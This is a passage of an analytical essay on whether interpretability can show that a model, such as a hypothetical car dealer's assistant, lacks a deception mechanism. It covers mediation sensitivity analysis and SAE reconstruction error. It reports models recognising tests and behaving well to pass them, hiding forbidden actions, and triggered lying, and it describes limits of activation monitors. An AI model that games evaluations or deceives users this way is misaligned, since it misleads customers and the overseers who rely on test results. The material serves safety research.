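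| Smallest effect that matters (T) | Value of both parameters that could hide it |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.43 |
| 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 9.5 |

A null result is thus much better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

We also can't safely assume that RR1 is moderate when the suspected mechanism has a trigger. Suppose the car dealer's assistant almost always lies when a buyer makes the remark about the mechanic, and otherwise lies once in a million conversations. If U is whether the buyer makes that remark, RR1 is about a million and BF nearly equals RR2, so the bound depends almost entirely on how unevenly the trigger is distributed between the groups being compared.

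### Other ways to measure hidden confounding

Sometimes the data alone set tighter limits than BF does. In an example from Sjölander and Waernbaum, the observed frequencies rule out a direct effect of zero, however strong the confounding, even though the observed direct effect of 1.39 looks fairly fragile, with an E-value of 2.13. Using these frequencies and the correct bounding factors, they can place the unobservable risk for exposed people whose mediator stays at its unexposed value between 0.65 and 0.90, and the true value is 0.81.

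Such gains are uncommon. The new upper limit was more than 20% closer to the truth than the simple one in only 8% of a million simulated cases. The improved bounds also apply only to mediators with two possible values, whereas a feature's activation can vary continuously.

Imai and colleagues use one parameter, a correlation called ρ, which suits continuous measurements. Researchers fit one regression to predict the mediator and another to predict the outcome. If a confounder affects both the mediator and the outcome, the errors of the two regressions will be correlated, and ρ is that correlation. Researchers cannot estimate ρ from the data, so they recalculate the indirect effect for a range of values of ρ.

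In the Klan experiment, the indirect effect stays negative unless ρ is below −0.68. ρ² is the share of the mediator's leftover variance that the confounder explains, multiplied by the same share for the outcome. A confounder that mattered equally for both would therefore have to explain 68% of each and push them in opposite directions. Political ideology would probably push them in the same direction, which would make the finding stronger. The method assumes that the regressions have the right form, and it does not cover common causes that the exposure affects. Lindmark extends the approach to confounders of the exposure.

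Zhang and Ding's *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) summarises the result as a robustness value. A value of 10% means that a confounder would have to explain at least 10% of the remaining variation in the exposure, the mediator or the outcome to reduce the estimated effect to zero. For an unmeasured variable, shares of variation are easier to judge than regression coefficients. The method also handles several mediators at once, as a set of features would require.

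Differences are more useful than ratios when the total effect may be close to zero, as it often is for an absence claim. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, provide a bound for differences. They first reduce all the background variables to a "bridge score", which consists of two numbers: how likely a given mediator value is with the treatment and without it. Among people with the same score, the error from confounding is at most

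√(v × (γ − 1)).

Here v is the variance in the expected outcome due to the confounder, and γ is the largest factor by which any value of the confounder becomes more common among people with that mediator value. If the expected outcome has a standard deviation of 1 point due to the confounder (v = 1) and γ is 5, the error is at most 2 points. The full calculation needs one correction for each treatment group, so the total error could reach 4 points. To help analysts choose v, Ohnishi and Li compare it with the variation in the outcome that remains after accounting for the observed variables.

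### Which assumptions a network makes unnecessary

Most of these methods exist because epidemiologists cannot set the mediator's value. Interpretability researchers can set the features' values by patching, so no hidden variable influences those values in a patched run.

This matters because networks contain many common causes that the exposure affects. The prompt changes the early layers, which influence both the features in a later layer and, through other routes, the output. A regression of the output on the features' activations could therefore be badly wrong, for the same reason as in the sleep example. Patching avoids the problem because it calculates the effect instead of inferring it from correlations.

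Confounding is a problem again if the team only observes the model. For example, in the comparison of 43 features during concealment and confession mentioned at the start, something else in the model might cause both the concealment and the features' higher activity.

Imai and colleagues also assume that the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how that value came about. This is often doubtful for people, since lowering blood pressure with a drug may not have the same effect as lowering it with exercise. It holds exactly for a network's activations, because later layers receive only the numbers. But the patched activations may not fit the rest. A model processing a prompt about a commission might never produce no-commission features without patching, so its response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

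That leaves three sources of uncertainty. The test inputs may differ from those in actual use, the replacement values may put the model in an unnatural state, and the features may be poor measures of the concepts in their labels.

### How a badly measured mediator shifts the effect

*Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for researchers, notes that measurement error has received much less attention than confounding. A small linear example shows why measurement error matters.

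Suppose the commission affects the assistant only through M*, how strongly the model represents the sale as good for its employer. The commission raises M* by 5, and each unit of M* raises the preference for "no accident" by 2, so the total effect is 10, all of it indirect. The researchers cannot measure M* directly. They record M = M* + e, where e is random error. Among conversations with the same commission, M* has variance 4 and e has variance 1.

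They then predict the preference from the commission and M. Only four-fifths of the variation in M is real, so the coefficient on M is 2 × 4/5 = 1.6 instead of 2. The commission still raises M by 5 on average, so the estimated indirect effect is 5 × 1.6 = 8. The other 2 points appear as a direct effect. In general, if λ is the share of the variance in M that is real,

- measured indirect effect = λ × true indirect effect
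- measured direct effect = true direct effect + (1 − λ) × true indirect effect

These are the same 8 and 2 as in the original car example, but here there is no second pathway.

More data does not solve this. In *The trouble with triples*, Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill (2023) simulated genetic studies in which the mediator carried the whole effect but all the measurements contained error. With 200 subjects, a standard method correctly chose full mediation 41% of the time and wrongly chose partial mediation 39% of the time. With 5,000 subjects, the method wrongly chose partial mediation in up to 88% of simulations. Full mediation with measurement error can produce exactly the same data as partial mediation without error, so a larger sample only strengthens the apparent evidence for the wrong model.

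The direction of the bias also depends on which variable contains the error. In simulations from *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, random error in the mediator made the indirect effect look too small, while random error in the exposure made it look too large.

In patching experiments, the error can come from the feature's direction, which may not match the direction the model uses, even though the team knows the feature's activation exactly. Suppose the commission moves the activations by 5 units along a direction u, and the preference rises by 2 for each unit along u. The team patches a feature with direction v, whose cosine similarity with u is c. Patching removes 5c units along v, and only a fraction c of that movement is along u. The measured indirect effect is therefore 5c × 2c, or 10c², so c² plays the role of λ. If c is 0.89, the result is again about 8 indirect and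 2 direct.

A misaligned feature can also produce a false indirect effect. Suppose the commission moves the activations only along u, while the preference depends only on a perpendicular direction w, so the commission has no effect on the answer. If v has a cosine of 0.89 with u and 0.45 with w, patching v removes about 4.5 units along v, which lowers the activations by 2 units along w and the preference by 4 points. The team would measure an indirect effect of 4 and a direct effect of −4, although both are actually zero.

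### Three sensitivity parameters for networks

None of the statistical methods above was designed for these uncertainties. The three parameters proposed here, one for each, are new and untested.

**The input factor, K.** This is the factor from the section on worst inputs, which compares how common each kind of input is in deployment and in testing. There it limited how often large effects occur. It also limits their average size, because Ding and VanderWeele's argument works for any quantity that cannot be negative. Deployment and testing take the place of the exposed and unexposed groups, and the size of the unexplained effect takes the place of the risk. K then corresponds to RR2. RR1 becomes the ratio of the largest unexplained effect to the smallest, which for a mechanism with a trigger may be enormous. BF is then practically K, so

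average unexplained effect in deployment ≤ K × average unexplained effect in testing.

Suppose the unexplained effect changes the probability of a false answer by 0.02 on average in testing, and the developer will accept a change of up to 0.1. The claim survives as long as K is at most 5. The bound still doesn't cover kinds of conversation that the tests left out.

The **replacement error, s,** is the number of points by which the patched run's score might be wrong. It applies only to that run because the other two runs in a mediation analysis of a network are natural. If the score should have been higher by s, the direct effect is larger by s and the indirect effect is smaller by the same amount. A team can estimate s roughly by taking replacement values from several prompts that have no commission. If the patched run scores 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1, s should be at least 1.1. Close agreement among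 the scores would be encouraging, but every replacement could be unnatural in the same way.

**The label share, λ,** is the fraction of the effect credited to the features the team has read that really belongs to the concepts in their labels. In the simplest geometric case, it is the squared cosine. The 73% from the earlier test of neuron descriptions is a possible starting point. Poor measurement can also make the explained part look too small, as in the linear example. But a team claiming absence should make the assumption less favourable to its claim, which is that some of the effect credited to "reassuring tone" belongs to something else.

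Suppose the features the team has read carry an average of 9.5 of the commission's 10 points across the test conversations. With some fairly mild values for the parameters, the unexplained effect grows like this:

| Adjustment | Assumed value | Average unexplained effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.5 |
| Replacement error | s = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Label share | λ = 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Input factor | K = 3 | Up to 5.7 |

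The replacement error reduces the explained part from 9.5 to 9. Only 90% of that, or 8.1, belongs to the labelled concepts, so 1.9 is unexplained in testing. In deployment, the average could be three times as large. The calculation assumes that the unexplained part always pushes towards the false answer. It also assumes that the parts add up, which depends on how much they interact, and therefore on how sharply the score curves.

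The team could report the result as a tipping point, like an E-value. With these values of s and λ, the claim that unexplained parts contribute less than 5 points on average in deployment would hold for any K below about 2.6. A reader who thought that some kinds of conversation were three times as common among real customers would have a specific reason to reject the claim.

Choosing the values is the weak point, as in epidemiology, because a team that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose mild ones. But the team can test s and λ with more runs of the model, whereas the Klan experiment's data contain no information about ρ. The team would need records of real conversations to estimate K, and those records would omit any trigger that no customer has used yet.

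## The case that absence claims should be replaced by narrower ones

A team that runs a sensitivity analysis and states its margins for error is still making a claim about the whole model. Some researchers think interpretability cannot support a claim that broad. They would have the team say where it looked, which tools it used, and that it found no deception there, without claiming that the model contains none.

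### Two states that give the same reading

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that observers can only judge differences they can perceive, and that this applies to interpretability probes, meaning tools that read a model's activations. Let φ(s) be the activations the model produces on input s, and let p be the probe. Then

if p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), it follows that φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂),

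but the reverse does not hold. Different readings prove that the model distinguishes the two inputs. Equal readings do not prove that it fails to, if the probe gives the same reading for two different states that the model can produce.

Suppose the car dealer's assistant holds only two numbers at some layer. The first tracks how reassuring its tone is, and the second tracks whether the vehicle history lists an accident. The team's probe reads only the first number.

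| | State when the history lists an accident | State when it lists none | Probe readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that registers the accident | (3, 4) | (3, 0) | 3 and 3 |
| Model that overlooks the accident | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 and 3 |

The readings are identical for both models, but the difference between the models matters a great deal. If both tell a customer there was no accident, the one that registers the accident may be lying, while the other is mistaken.

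A probe that loses no information is an exception. If the probe reported both numbers, or their sum and difference, equal readings would prove that the states were equal, but only for the activations that the probe read. The model might still hold information about the accident at another token, where a later attention head could pick it up.

SAE features alone do not qualify for this exception, because two activations can have the same feature values but different reconstruction errors. The features and the error together qualify because they add up to the original activation, but a team can record the error without knowing what any of it means.

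The exception is also of limited use. Mahran notes that a system able to copy its prompt must distinguish every input from every other. Language models can usually copy a prompt, so a lossless probe would find some difference between almost any two prompts. That wouldn't tell the team whether the model *uses* a difference to deceive customers. Mahran says that drawing a distinction is necessary but not sufficient for an ability, and the same holds for deception.

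Claims that a mechanism is present have a similar weakness. Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because it did not correct for the number of tests. Similarly, a probe on an untrained network could give different readings for honest and dishonest prompts just because the words differ. The network would distinguish the prompts without having a mechanism for deception.

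Mahran's result therefore shows that a probe that loses information cannot *prove* that a mechanism is absent. A search that finds nothing is still evidence of absence if it would probably have found the mechanism had there been one.

### How much of the model the search covered

Barez and colleagues are more concerned with how little of a model anyone examines. They describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit.

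A short calculation shows what that null result is worth. Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has such a circuit. Suppose also that the circuit is in one place, is equally likely to be anywhere, and is easy to recognise. After finding nothing in 30% of the model, the team should lower its estimate to

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2%.

If it had examined 90%, the estimate would fall to 1.1%. "We found no deception circuit" is true in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know the coverage cannot tell which estimate to use.

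Most of these assumptions favour the team. Barez and colleagues say that their example assumes someone can measure the examined share. The circuit's location is also not random with respect to the search, because teams often examine the parts that affect the output most on their test prompts, and a mechanism that those prompts never trigger would rank near the bottom.

The assumption that the circuit is in one place may be too pessimistic. If it had five parts scattered at random, a search of 30% of the model would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of including at least one of them. But the team would have to recognise deception from a fragment, such as an attention head that looks up the commission.

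Choosing which features to examine by their labels causes a different problem. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a team studies 1,000 SAE features selected for their relevance to malicious behaviour. It finds none that contribute to deception and concludes that safety training has worked. It could have missed features that contribute to deception but have harmless labels.

Researchers may not be able to settle how a network works even after studying all of it closely. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained to perform group operations, a kind of abstract algebra. One group proposed an explanation in 2023, and a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete. In 2025, a third group showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader explanation. Researchers could likewise overlook part of how a language model answers customers.

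Barez and colleagues recommend that every report state what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations the team examined, and with which tools. The claim should name the parts searched, as in "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores". Attribution scores estimate how much each part contributes to an output.

That wording is much better than "no deception circuit exists", but it leaves out the prompts used to calculate the scores, and the top 10% depends on them. A claim about the car dealer's assistant should say something like "in 500 conversations about used cars, none of which mentioned a mechanic". A reader would then know that the search could not have found a lie that only the mechanic remark triggers.

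The claim should also specify what the team searched. Teams often search a proxy, such as an SAE or a replacement model, which may not work the way the original does. Barez and colleagues think a team that finds nothing in a proxy can say only that it did not find the mechanism in that proxy. They call this "far from a useful guarantee" where safety is critical.

### Two laboratories change direction

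Researchers would not need such careful wording if they could explain a whole model, but two of the laboratories that worked hardest on full explanation now prioritize other work.

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests with objective results. For example, researchers might try to discover a goal that someone else has secretly trained into a model.

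Some of the reasons were new opportunities, as models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as scheming and recognising when they are being tested. But the team was also disappointed with progress on full reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's. Existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and act over many steps.

Two of the specific complaints matter for claims of absence. One is that SAEs and similar methods have a significant approximation error, which "shows no signs of going away". The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that reduced the error, but it could not say what a lower, nonzero error meant or how low the error needed to be.

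The other complaint is about self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers switch one part off. Suppose the team switches off a feature in the car dealer's assistant and the false answer remains. The feature may be irrelevant, or it may have been producing the answer until a backup took over. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the part switched off has no role.

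Anthropic followed a year later. One reason Lindsey gives for the change of priorities announced on 3 December 2026 is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations directly.

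Another reason is that models have caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Researchers have also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but they are having more success translating activations into text.

These decisions suggest that a developer with a model to release next year should not count on having a full explanation of it. They don't show that full explanation is impossible. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it would work with more time and investment, and much of Lindsey's case is about urgency.

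The new work also mostly produces claims that something is present. An investigator explains something that happened, and a monitor raises an alarm when it detects something. A monitor that raises no alarm has only produced another null result, and Lindsey says that Anthropic's monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### How recent safety assessments word their findings

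Anthropic's pre-release assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 include both kinds of claim. The Sonnet 4.5 claims come from the account by Nanda and colleagues, and the Opus 4.6 claims come from work on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into text.

| Finding | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests | Absence within a search |
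| It misbehaved in about 8% after researchers weakened its awareness of being tested | Presence |
| Opus 4.6 sometimes believed that it was being tested without saying so | Presence |

The 0% result was accurate for the tests but would have been badly misleading about the model. Sonnet 4.5 had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found this by deriving a direction associated with test awareness from a single pair of prompts and subtracting it from the model's activations.

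Mahran analyses a similar situation. A model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws can behave exactly like the weaker model, and then no behavioural test can tell them apart. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating. The same applies to arguing that a model lacks a tendency to misbehave. Subtracting the direction avoided this problem because it changed the model instead of testing it again.

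The intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness, so the rate without any awareness could be higher than 8%. Nanda and colleagues also warn that it is hard to show that such a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness rather than a side effect of the intervention.

For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report "cases where Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". This is a claim that something is present, and they checked their case studies with other methods. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, the measured rate of awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The rate also changed as expected when researchers made the tests more realistic or adjusted the model's awareness directly.

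On ordinary conversations, where the model was not being tested, the NLA indicated awareness 4% of the time. This false-alarm rate helps readers judge the ten positive results, but to judge the other six evaluations they need to know how often the NLA misses awareness that is there. The measurements support the narrower claim that the search found awareness no more than 5% of the time on those six evaluations, but they don't justify saying that the model was unaware.

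The three findings in the table are all worded narrowly enough to be true, but someone summarising them could introduce a false claim. For example, a manager who reads "0% misaligned behaviour" could easily tell a customer that the model is aligned.

### What a safety case would then lack

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Suppose the safety case for the car dealer's assistant depends on the model not deceiving customers. The team can say only that it found no deception circuit among the top 10% of connections in 500 conversations.

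To get from the narrower claim to its conclusion, the safety case needs a further premise, that if the model could deceive customers in deployment, this search would probably have found the circuit responsible. But that premise concerns the parts the team did not search and the conversations it did not test. The narrower wording therefore makes the team's report more honest but does not strengthen the safety case.

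This is a good argument for continuing to seek fuller explanations, and some researchers think the laboratories have turned away from this goal too soon. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that people rarely make major scientific discoveries by choosing work with a foreseeable payoff within ten years, and complains that "everyone sure seems to have given up". Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if researchers judge every method by its performance on tasks, they will keep methods that score well at the expense of those that produce understanding. It adds that NLAs can invent the thoughts that a monitor is supposed to detect.

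Cammarata is more optimistic that models can be fully explained. Cammarata thinks researchers turned to SAEs because they misread early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In the last layer of InceptionV1, a closely studied image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99–100% were interpretable. If that carries over to language models, DeepMind's complaint about approximation error would be much weaker, although describing neurons correctly would still be a problem.

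For now, developers have to decide what to do without the missing premise. They could try to show how often their searches succeed, for example by planting mechanisms for another team to find. They could also rely on other safeguards. Barez and colleagues think that partial understanding combined with strong behavioural safeguards may be enough for general AI services, but not for settings such as high-stakes domains. They also point out that waiting for complete understanding would delay useful applications and feedback from real use.

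Other safeguards help only if they can catch what the search misses. Mahran shows that adding a monitor lets an evaluator distinguish more cases only if it separates at least two cases that the existing monitors cannot tell apart. Two probes that both measure the assistant's tone distinguish no more cases than one. Mahran also considers a model that controls one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning. If the evaluator checks that source against others that the model cannot influence, the model can hide only what all the others miss.

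For the car dealer's assistant, this suggests a safety case that doesn't need a claim of absence. The dealer has the vehicle histories, and the model cannot change them. A simple program could check every statement about accidents against the history and block false ones before the customer sees them. This would work even if the assistant contained a mechanism for lying about accidents.

This works because someone else has a record of the truth. It would not work if a customer asked whether the extended warranty was worth buying, since there is no record to check the answer against. Many of the uses that worry safety researchers have the same problem. A model that helps design its successor, for example, may make choices that nobody else can evaluate in time. A safety case for that use would still need a reason to believe that the unsearched part of the model is harmless.

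## Is the reconstruction error noise or computation?

A safety team would have reason to think the unsearched part is harmless if it contained only noise. This assumption is most tempting for the reconstruction error, the part of an activation that an SAE's features fail to rebuild. In the car example, all of the missing 2 points pass through this error if the SAE covers the whole residual stream. A high explained share is nearly as good as a complete one if the error is noise, but if the model computes with it, the error could contain the mechanism that the team claims is absent.

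The same prompt always gives the same error, so the error is not random in the ordinary sense. The important question is whether later layers use it. If they do, they might be using a feature that the SAE missed, or a known feature that it measured badly.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a theory in which some of the remainder is noise. They model an activation as a sum of features plus an estimation error caused by too few training examples. As evidence, they show that different models represent common words more similarly than rare ones. The noise seems to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have about 10 times as much. A good SAE should not reproduce this noise. But they measured how well models agree with each other, not what SAEs leave out. A rare mechanism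 would also act on rare inputs, so a larger remainder on those inputs could be noise or computation.

The essay *Lurking in the Noise* argues that apparent noise can hide a mechanism, using a story about a biologist whose model of a bacterium explains 90% of the variation in how much protein each RNA molecule yields. The other 10% looks like noise but comes from a folded piece of RNA that opens above 40 °C and switches on the bacterium's defences against heat. Heating therefore fails to sterilise it, and the biologist dies. The essay argues that training, like evolution, shapes whatever affects the result, whether or not a researcher's model covers it. If developers train a model until its visible features look harmless, the essay adds, they push the danger into the part they cannot see. The story does not show how often residuals hide mechanisms.

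Researchers have tried to settle the matter with four kinds of test:

| Test | Result that suggests computation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the error from the activation | A simple formula predicts much of it | Whether later layers use it |
| Compare it with random changes of the same size | The error changes the output more | Whether the random changes were a fair comparison |
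| Delete it from a circuit | The behaviour breaks | Whether the model lost information or received an unnatural input |
| Delete it, then restore later features | The behaviour returns | What the error contributed to those features |

### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map, a fixed table of weights, to predict the reconstruction error from the activation. In the two Gemma models, the map predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

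Testing whether a linear map can predict an SAE's error from the activation helps detect missing features. If an SAE has no feature for mechanics, the error contains the whole mechanic direction whenever the topic comes up, and a linear map can pick that direction out of the activation. Errors on features the SAE has learned are harder to predict this way. For example, some SAEs set a feature to zero unless its strength passes a threshold. If "reassuring tone" has a true strength of 0.8 and the threshold is 1, the SAE sets it to zero and the 0.8 ends up in the error.

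Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. They then compared SAEs of different sizes with about the same number of features active at once. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, larger SAEs had less linear error, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. The total followed a curve that levelled off above the nonlinear error. With invented numbers, the pattern looks like this:

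| Share of the activation's variance | Small SAE | Large SAE | Limit for ever larger SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear error | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Nonlinear error | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Total unexplained | 20% | 15% | 12% |

Of the small SAE's 20%, 8 points come from what Engels and colleagues call absent features, and would disappear if the SAE had enough features. Another 2 points are linear error that no larger SAE would remove, and 10 are nonlinear error. The last column is an extrapolation. At some other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat as SAEs grew, although there were few SAEs to compare.

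They also checked whether linear and nonlinear error differ in kind. One check relies on the fact that a linear formula can predict a vector's squared length if the vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features. Suppose two perpendicular features are each either off or on, with strengths of 2 and 3 when on. The squared length is 4 or 9 when one is on and 13 when both are. Multiplying the first feature's strength by 2 and the second's by 3, then adding, gives the same numbers. Linear formulas predicted the squared length of linear error better than that of nonlinear error, as they should if linear error consists of missed features.

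The difference was smaller for new SAEs trained on each part. These left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. Features from the linear part scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. That gap is smaller than one would expect if only one part consisted of real features.

Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error is mostly the SAE's own mistakes. They tested this on artificial activations by adding noise to the SAE's output, and their estimate of these mistakes tracked the noise closely (a correlation of 0.90). But the method did not work as expected on activations built from random directions, so the split may not be reliable for every kind of data. Choosing feature strengths more slowly and carefully reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.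 Poorly chosen strengths are therefore probably not the main cause, though the limit on how many features can be active at once still could be.

The last experiment matters most for claims that a model lacks a mechanism. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part recovered roughly as much as its size would predict, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. On average, then, the model's predictions depend on both parts, so a team cannot dismiss the nonlinear part as having no effect.

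### A fairer kind of random error

Another test is whether the error does more damage than a random change of the same size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and compared this with moving the activations the same distance in random directions. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the next-token predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random changes did. The gap varied a lot, with many reconstructions doing no more damage than random changes and others doing far more.

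*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that much of the gap came from using random directions as the comparison, which weakens the evidence that SAEs systematically lose something important. Suppose an activation has 100 numbers and the output depends on only 4 of them. A random direction puts an average of 4% of its squared length into those 4 numbers, so moving the activation in that direction barely changes the output. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions in which they vary most tend to affect the output more.

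They therefore generated pairs of artificial activations with the same pattern of variation as real ones, and used the difference between the two activations in each pair as the random direction. At layer 6, the SAE errors and changes in these random directions had nearly the same effect. At other layers, the gap was generally smaller than before, but the results varied a lot. Using differences between two real activations gave similar results.

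This removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually damaging at layer 6, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is a mixture of features. An error that does as much damage as such a mixture could well contain things the model uses.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. These SAEs can leave a large error that has little effect on the predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened those errors, the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply, while two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect, and a developer can reduce the average effect without explaining any more of the activation.

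### Error nodes in circuits

The feature circuits that Marks and colleagues built for Pythia-70M show what the error does for a particular behaviour, which averages over ordinary text do not. They included each error as a node alongside the features and estimated its indirect effect by the same method. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted subject-verb agreement.

They also ran the reverse test, switching off only a few nodes of the feature circuits and leaving every SAE error in place. The model lost its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. The errors were necessary for good performance, but they did not provide a separate route to the right answer. This is encouraging for absence claims, since the most worrying mechanism would run through the error alone. But the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for, so the test cannot rule out an error-only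 route for a behaviour that nobody has observed.

The disruption may occur because later layers lose information that only the error carried, or because training never exposed them to activations without the error. Researchers who edit features often avoid this disruption by keeping the error. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), a study of how models reason, does this so that its interventions don't degrade the model. This precaution is sensible for editing, but in an audit it means that turning down a deception feature leaves whatever the error contains in place.

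### Restoring what the error helps to compute

A team from AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to find out what the errors contribute in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". They first found that average faithfulness was misleading, because its denominator gets close to zero when the model is nearly undecided. When they counted only the prompts where the model was confident, about a third of the total, the average for a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

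Next, they set the residual stream errors at the last word to their average values in all but the last two layers. Faithfulness dropped to 0.13. With the errors still at their averages, they gave selected features in later layers their original values back. They had hoped that one feature for plural subjects, at layer 18, would be enough. It wasn't, but restoring the 25 or so most important features in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to about 0.8. That is roughly three quarters of the lost performance:

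(0.8 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) = 77%.

Much of the errors' effect on this task therefore seems to pass through features that SAEs capture a few layers later. The team favours the explanation that the model builds some features over several layers, and that an SAE captures a feature only once it is complete, so the earlier steps count as error. They also considered the simpler possibility that the SAEs in the earlier layers missed some features.

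When the team replaced a sentence's reconstruction errors with those from a matching sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or vice versa, the model shifted towards the other verb form. This suggests that the errors contain information about the subject, which counts against a commenter's explanation that deleting them disrupts the model only by giving later layers an unnatural input.

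This is only partly reassuring for a claim that the model lacks a mechanism. Suppose the computation that leads the car dealer's assistant to hide an accident falls within the SAEs' reconstruction error, and its result then activates a known feature for "no accident". The team would see the feature but not what caused it. The same problem lowers the replacement score in circuit tracing.

The team also trained probes on the error alone to detect whether statements such as "The city of Baku is in Ukraine" were true, and the error contained enough information for this. These probes at first seemed to work better than probes trained on the full activation, but that was probably due to how the team had trained them. When the team used the probes' directions to push the model towards answering "True", the direction from the error worked less well than the one from the full activation. So some of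 a model's information about truth can end up in the error, although this doesn't show how much the model relies on it there.

### Whether better dictionaries shrink the error

If missing features cause much of the error, more features should help, but even a very large dictionary, or set of features, can leave a lot out. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, which can list all the London boroughs even though an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Someone who treated a missing feature as missing knowledge would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't list the rest.

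One research team tried narrowing the subject instead of adding features. They trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical text, mostly exam questions, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs did, across different numbers of active features. A linear map also predicted less of the remaining error, which suggests that the medical SAEs had learned features the general ones missed. However, the medical SAEs scored higher than the general ones on the team's measure of nonlinear error. The improvement must have come from the linear part, which fits the earlier finding that nonlinear error is hard to remove.

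A safety team could likewise train an SAE on conversations with car buyers. That would probably help the SAE capture ordinary features of the job, but to find a deception mechanism, the team would need text in which the mechanism is active. O'Neill and colleagues cite research in which SAEs trained on pretraining-style text had no features for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on chats did. A team with only the first kind of SAE might have reported that a chat model had no refusal mechanism.

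### Dictionaries that change with the seed

The boundary between features and error also depends on chance, because SAE training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same model and data, but from different starting points, learned substantially different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) covers five SAE designs, and its title suggests that individual features change with the seed while the larger spaces they span recur.

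Eliminating the error would not solve this problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves it for a very simple case, an activation that always lies along one direction v with some strength a. Take a direction u perpendicular to v, and give the SAE two features:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u
d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If both features have strength a/(2 cos θ), the u parts cancel and the sum is exactly av. Reversed copies of the features handle negative values of a. A second SAE can do the same with a different perpendicular direction u′. Any feature from one SAE then has a cosine similarity of magnitude cos²θ with any feature from the other. When θ is 80°, this is only 0.03, so both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly with almost unrelated features.

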